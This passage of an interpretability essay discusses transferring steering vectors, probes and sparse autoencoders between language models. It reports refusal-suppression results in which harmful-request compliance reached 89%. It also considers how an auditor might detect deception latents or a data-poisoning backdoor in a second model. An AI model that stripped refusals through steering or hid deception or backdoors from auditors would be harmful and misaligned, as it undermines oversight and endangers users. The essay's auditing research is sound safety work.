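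The difference is a tendency rather than a firm result. Sadeghi and Becker had decided in advance to count 80% or more as strong sharing and less than 50% as weak, which left nine of the 12 cases inconclusive. The models' own probes were also nearly perfect, which makes moved probes look closer to them than they are. On a scale that corrects for this, moved probes kept 65% to 79% and were still ahead in nine cases. The maps also fitted the texts about truthfulness and sentiment less well than neutral text, so some of the loss in steering may come from the maps' poor coverage rather than a difference between the models.

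For an auditor, this suggests that a warning signal would be easier to carry over than a means of control.

### Where transfer falls short

Other experiments found much larger differences between families. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) reports attempts to suppress refusals in other models using a steering vector from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Two larger Llama models complied with 89% and 84% of harmful requests, but two Qwen models complied with only 20% and 29%. A simpler method, which pairs layers by relative depth, worked better in the smaller Qwen model, where compliance reached 52%, but compliance stayed below 3% in the other three.

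Armstrong and colleagues also moved a direction into that smaller Qwen model, where it recovered at least 97% of the effect. This doesn't directly contradict the other result, because they were inducing refusals and the other experiment removed them. When Armstrong and colleagues removed refusals with a single moved direction, average recovery was also lower, at 82%, but it rose to 101% when they fitted a separate map for every layer.

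Some tests are too weak to show whether steering vectors transfer between models. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) summarises Agarwal's study of 20 ordered pairs of models. Vectors moved from one model to another had the intended effect in 71.0% of comparisons, the models' own vectors in 68.0%, and the baseline in 65.7%. The moved vectors' advantage was not statistically significant. If a model's own vectors barely beat the baseline, we can't learn much from whether moved vectors beat it.

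Averages can also hide failures. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, took steering vectors that make the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model answer in a particular language and moved them to the 9-billion-parameter model. The vectors for some languages transferred almost perfectly and others hardly at all, with few in between, even though both models belong to the same family.

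### One dictionary for several models

Chen and colleagues transferred whole SAEs as well as single directions. To use model A's SAE on model B, they mapped B's activations into A's space, ran the SAE there, and mapped the result back. Each latent keeps its index and could keep its label. Starting from a transferred SAE, they trained a good SAE for the larger model with 30% to 50% less computation than starting from scratch.

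Without further training, the moved SAE was clearly worse than one trained on the larger model. One reason is that the smaller Gemma model has 2,304 dimensions and the larger one has 3,584, so a moved SAE can't detect anything that lies entirely in the remaining 1,280. If the larger model has features that the smaller one lacks, this method may miss them.

SAE latents can also help transfer single directions between models. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) describes a steering vector by the strengths of SAE latents and maps those strengths to the larger Gemma model. This steered the model better than mapping the activations, as expected if the latents correspond to features that both models have. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) instead fits its map on the vectors that turn a model's final activations into scores for the next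 token. Steering vectors transferred from smaller Llama 3 models had effects similar to those of the original vectors in most cases.

Another approach is to train one dictionary on several models from the start. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does this for vision models. With x₁ for the first model's activations on an image, its encoder calculates the strengths

z = TopK(E₁(x₁ − b))

and the second model's decoder uses the same strengths to rebuild the second model's activations:

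x̂₂ = zD₂

Training uses every combination of encoder and decoder, so each latent has a direction in every model and researchers don't have to match latents afterwards. Crosscoders, which researchers use to compare language models, also give each latent one direction per model.

However, we can't count the shared latents to measure how similar the models are, because training favors shared latents. A latent that belongs only to model A should have a direction of length zero in B. According to *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), this practically never happens in a standard crosscoder. The paper's alternative reserves some latents for A, some for B and the rest for both. A's reserved latents can't help rebuild B's activations, and errors in rebuilding B's activations don't affect their training.

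This makes it easier to look for differences, but researchers have to decide in advance how many latents to reserve for each model. A latent reserved for A could still represent something that B also has, so researchers have to check each candidate difference in both models.

### The same data or the same world

How far these results extend to unfamiliar models depends on why the models agree. The spikes in number embeddings showed that models can agree because of simple statistics of the text they learned from. Such agreement is useful if the next model learns from similar text, but it gives little reason to expect the same features in a model trained on something else. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the two models in each Pythia, GPT-2 or Gemma pair learned from the same data. Armstrong and colleagues' five families come from different developers, but their training data presumably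 overlap a great deal.

Murphy and Brostow (2026) provide a better test in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. They compared 23 language models with 19 image classifiers trained without text. In each language model, they calculated the direction that most increases a word's score. In each classifier, they calculated the direction that most increases the score of a class, such as a kind of dog. They fitted a rotation between the two sets of directions using almost 600 class names, then tested it on 120 others.

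Adding a language model's rotated direction to a classifier raised the odds of the corresponding class about twentyfold on average. The effect appeared both ways in all 437 pairs of models and nearly disappeared when the class names were in the wrong order. This is real convergence between models trained on very different data. But on Murphy and Brostow's logarithmic scale, the transferred directions had only 20% to 23% of the effect of a model's own directions. About two-thirds of the increase went to closely related classes, so most of what carried over was the broad category.

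Even here, the training data weren't fully independent. People chose and named the 1,000 classes, so the classifiers learned roughly the categories that English words describe. Vision models trained without such classes did not align with the language models on this measure, although their activations did align. So we have some basis for predicting that an unfamiliar model will have broad, common categories, but much less for predicting finer distinctions.

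### Checking a second model for deception

Suppose researchers find a group of 20 latents in one layer of model A that are active when A deceives a user. An auditor wants to know whether model B deceives people in the same way. The auditor has good reason to look inside B, since Barez and colleagues warn that measures based on behaviour alone are not robust to sophisticated failures such as deception. The finding in A can help only if several things are true.

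First, the group in A has to be involved in deceiving, not just in recognising deception. In a small set of examples, latents that respond to crime novels could look very similar to latents involved in deceiving. If the group is involved, ablating it should make A deceive less without damaging unrelated abilities.

The map from A to B also has to cover deception, which is much harder than refusal. It is easy to write 16 harmful requests and see whether a model refuses them, but nobody can write 16 prompts that reliably make an unfamiliar model deceive its user. The auditor could ask B to play a liar, but B might use different features for acting than for deceiving. A map fitted on ordinary text has no examples of the model deceiving its user, and for refusal such a map had a recovery of only 54%.

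If the map does lead to a matching group, that group must also have the same function in B. The auditor can test this by changing the group's activations and comparing the effect with that of random directions of the same size. According to Armstrong and colleagues, Syed mapped a direction for misaligned behaviour across four families of models in 2026. The mapped direction changed the models' behaviour, which would have looked like a successful transfer without this comparison, but random directions changed it about as much.

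Even a good average match between A and B wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose A's SAE has 16,384 latents, each with a counterpart in B at a correlation of 0.9, so the average is 0.9. If the 20 deception latents instead had no counterpart and correlations of 0, the average would still be 0.899. The same applies to a map's overall accuracy. If deception accounts for 0.1% of the variation in B's activations, a map can miss it entirely and still explain 99.9% of the variation.

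The latents that matter, such as those for deception, are also unlikely to be typical. Deception is presumably complex and, we hope, rare. Complex latents matched much less closely than simple ones between Pythia and Mamba.

A positive result is therefore more useful to the auditor than a negative one. If the moved group is active in B, the auditor has a specific hypothesis to test there. If it is inactive, B might not deceive, the map might have missed the group, or B might deceive through other features.

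### Should researchers study what recurs?

Schiffman argues that anyone who studies a single network risks describing accidents of one training run. His algorithmic cores are meant to identify what all networks that solve a task have in common. A finding that holds for many models also remains useful when a developer replaces one of them.

But the most serious risks may lie in features that don't recur across models. Suppose someone has tampered with one model's training data so that a rare phrase makes it write insecure code. No other model has this feature, so a researcher who keeps only what recurs would discard it. Simon and colleagues expect a theory of deep learning to favour accurate average-case predictions over worst-case guarantees. That is reasonable for a theory of how networks learn, but an auditor has to consider the worst case.

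The two aims can support each other, since an auditor who knows what most models have in common can concentrate on the rest. At present, though, the rest is still too much to examine, because most latents can differ even between two SAEs for the same model.

The auditor could train several SAEs on B and keep only the latents that appear in most of them but have no counterpart in A. This would remove many false differences, but it could also remove the feature for the rare phrase, because SAEs recover rarely active features least reliably.
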